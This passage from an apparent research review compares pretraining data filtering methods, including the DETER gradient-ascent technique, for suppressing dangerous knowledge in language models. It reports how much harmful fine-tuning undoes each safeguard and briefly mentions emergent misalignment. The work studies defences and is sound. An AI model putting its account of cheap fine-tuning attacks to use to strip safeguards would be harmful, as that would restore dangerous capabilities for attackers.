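Filtering gives a model nothing to learn from on the dangerous subject, but it doesn't train the model against learning the subject from what remains. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, published in November, added such training. They filtered out the most medical documents, containing 20% of all tokens, and then used a quarter of the removed text as negative examples throughout pretraining. In simplified form, the method is

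Every step: θ ← θ − η∇ℓ(θ; kept text)

After every 50th step: θ ← θ + cη∇ℓ(θ; removed medical text)

Here θ is the model's weights, ℓ is the loss, and c sets the strength of the suppression. Because of the plus sign, each step makes the model worse at predicting medical text. Ordinary training between these steps repairs the damage to its predictions on other subjects.

Glarou and Jaggi tested models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters. Medicine stood in for dangerous knowledge, and biology was the closest subject to be preserved. The table gives results for the largest size. The middle columns show how much higher each model's loss on correct answers was than an unfiltered model's. The last column shows how much medical text each model needed to predict such text as well as the unfiltered model.

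| Method | Added loss, medical questions | Added loss, biology questions | Fine-tuning tokens to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million |
| DETER | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million |

RMU damaged medical knowledge the most before fine-tuning but added little resistance to fine-tuning, so a developer can't judge durability from the released model's test scores. DETER took about 20 times as much fine-tuning to undo as document filtering, up from three times at the smallest size. It also damaged biology knowledge less than RMU or token filtering did.

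These ratios are large, but the numbers they compare are small. Two million tokens is about 0.01% of what the model saw in pretraining, and the attack succeeded against every method. When the researchers extended the attack, the token-filtered model eventually became as resistant as the DETER model on medical questions. The attacker chose the best learning rate and schedule, but rescaling the weights might make the attack even faster.

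The recovery figures are also much smaller than the 305 million tokens in Deep Ignorance, but the studies differ in model size, subject and measure. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, whereas answering questions requires facts. Counts of fine-tuning tokens are therefore comparable only within a study.

Nobody yet knows whether resistance will keep growing with model size. Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models needed less fine-tuning relative to their pretraining, while Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed more. DETER's advantage grew with size, which is promising, but Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once, and their largest models had about a billion parameters.

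### Costs and lost knowledge

Filtering takes little compute. Its main drawback is that a developer has to choose the forbidden subjects before pretraining and can't easily change them afterward. If testers later find a gap in the filter, closing it may require training the model again. Filtering also doesn't affect models that are already public, so an attacker can use one of those instead, unless the new model is considerably more capable.

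Legitimate users lose knowledge too. Virologists and vaccine developers need much of the same material as someone planning an attack, and general ability scores may not reveal the loss. For example, the strong filter's list of terms would flag many ordinary immunology papers. O'Brien and colleagues expect better classifiers to reduce such errors. However, Tse and colleagues point out that researchers don't yet know which training content produces which abilities, so even an accurate classifier may remove the wrong text. Wrongly flagging a document does more harm with DETER, because the model may be trained against the document's content as well as miss it.

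Filtering's main weakness is that a model can still use sensitive information in documents it is given, but a hosting provider can use this to recover some of the loss. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving a filtered model access to a database of sensitive papers when it serves trusted users, and withholding the database from everyone else. The developer of an open-weight model can't restrict access this way, because anyone can attach their own documents.

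### Harms that don't depend on rare knowledge

Filtering works best when a harm requires precise facts that appear in few documents. O'Brien and colleagues tested it on harms that don't depend on such facts by comparing two existing 1.7-billion-parameter chat models, one of which was trained on data without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning, and it was more susceptible to prompts full of harmful examples. They suggest that filtering can remove knowledge but not tendencies, such as being abusive or complying with any request, which a model can learn without special facts.

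Much of the harmful behavior that researchers tested in 2023, such as writing scam emails or hate speech, requires no rare knowledge. A model that can write a polite business letter can probably learn to write a fraudulent one from a few examples. Filtering the pretraining data also wouldn't obviously prevent emergent misalignment, which fine-tuning on insecure code or bad advice can cause.

Cyberattacks are harder to classify. Some depend on specialized techniques, but finding flaws in software also takes the general programming skill that makes a model useful. When OpenAI retrained gpt-oss for hacking, gaps in security knowledge caused few of its failures. Removing security texts from the training data would probably do little to limit a more capable model, and removing code would make the model far less useful.
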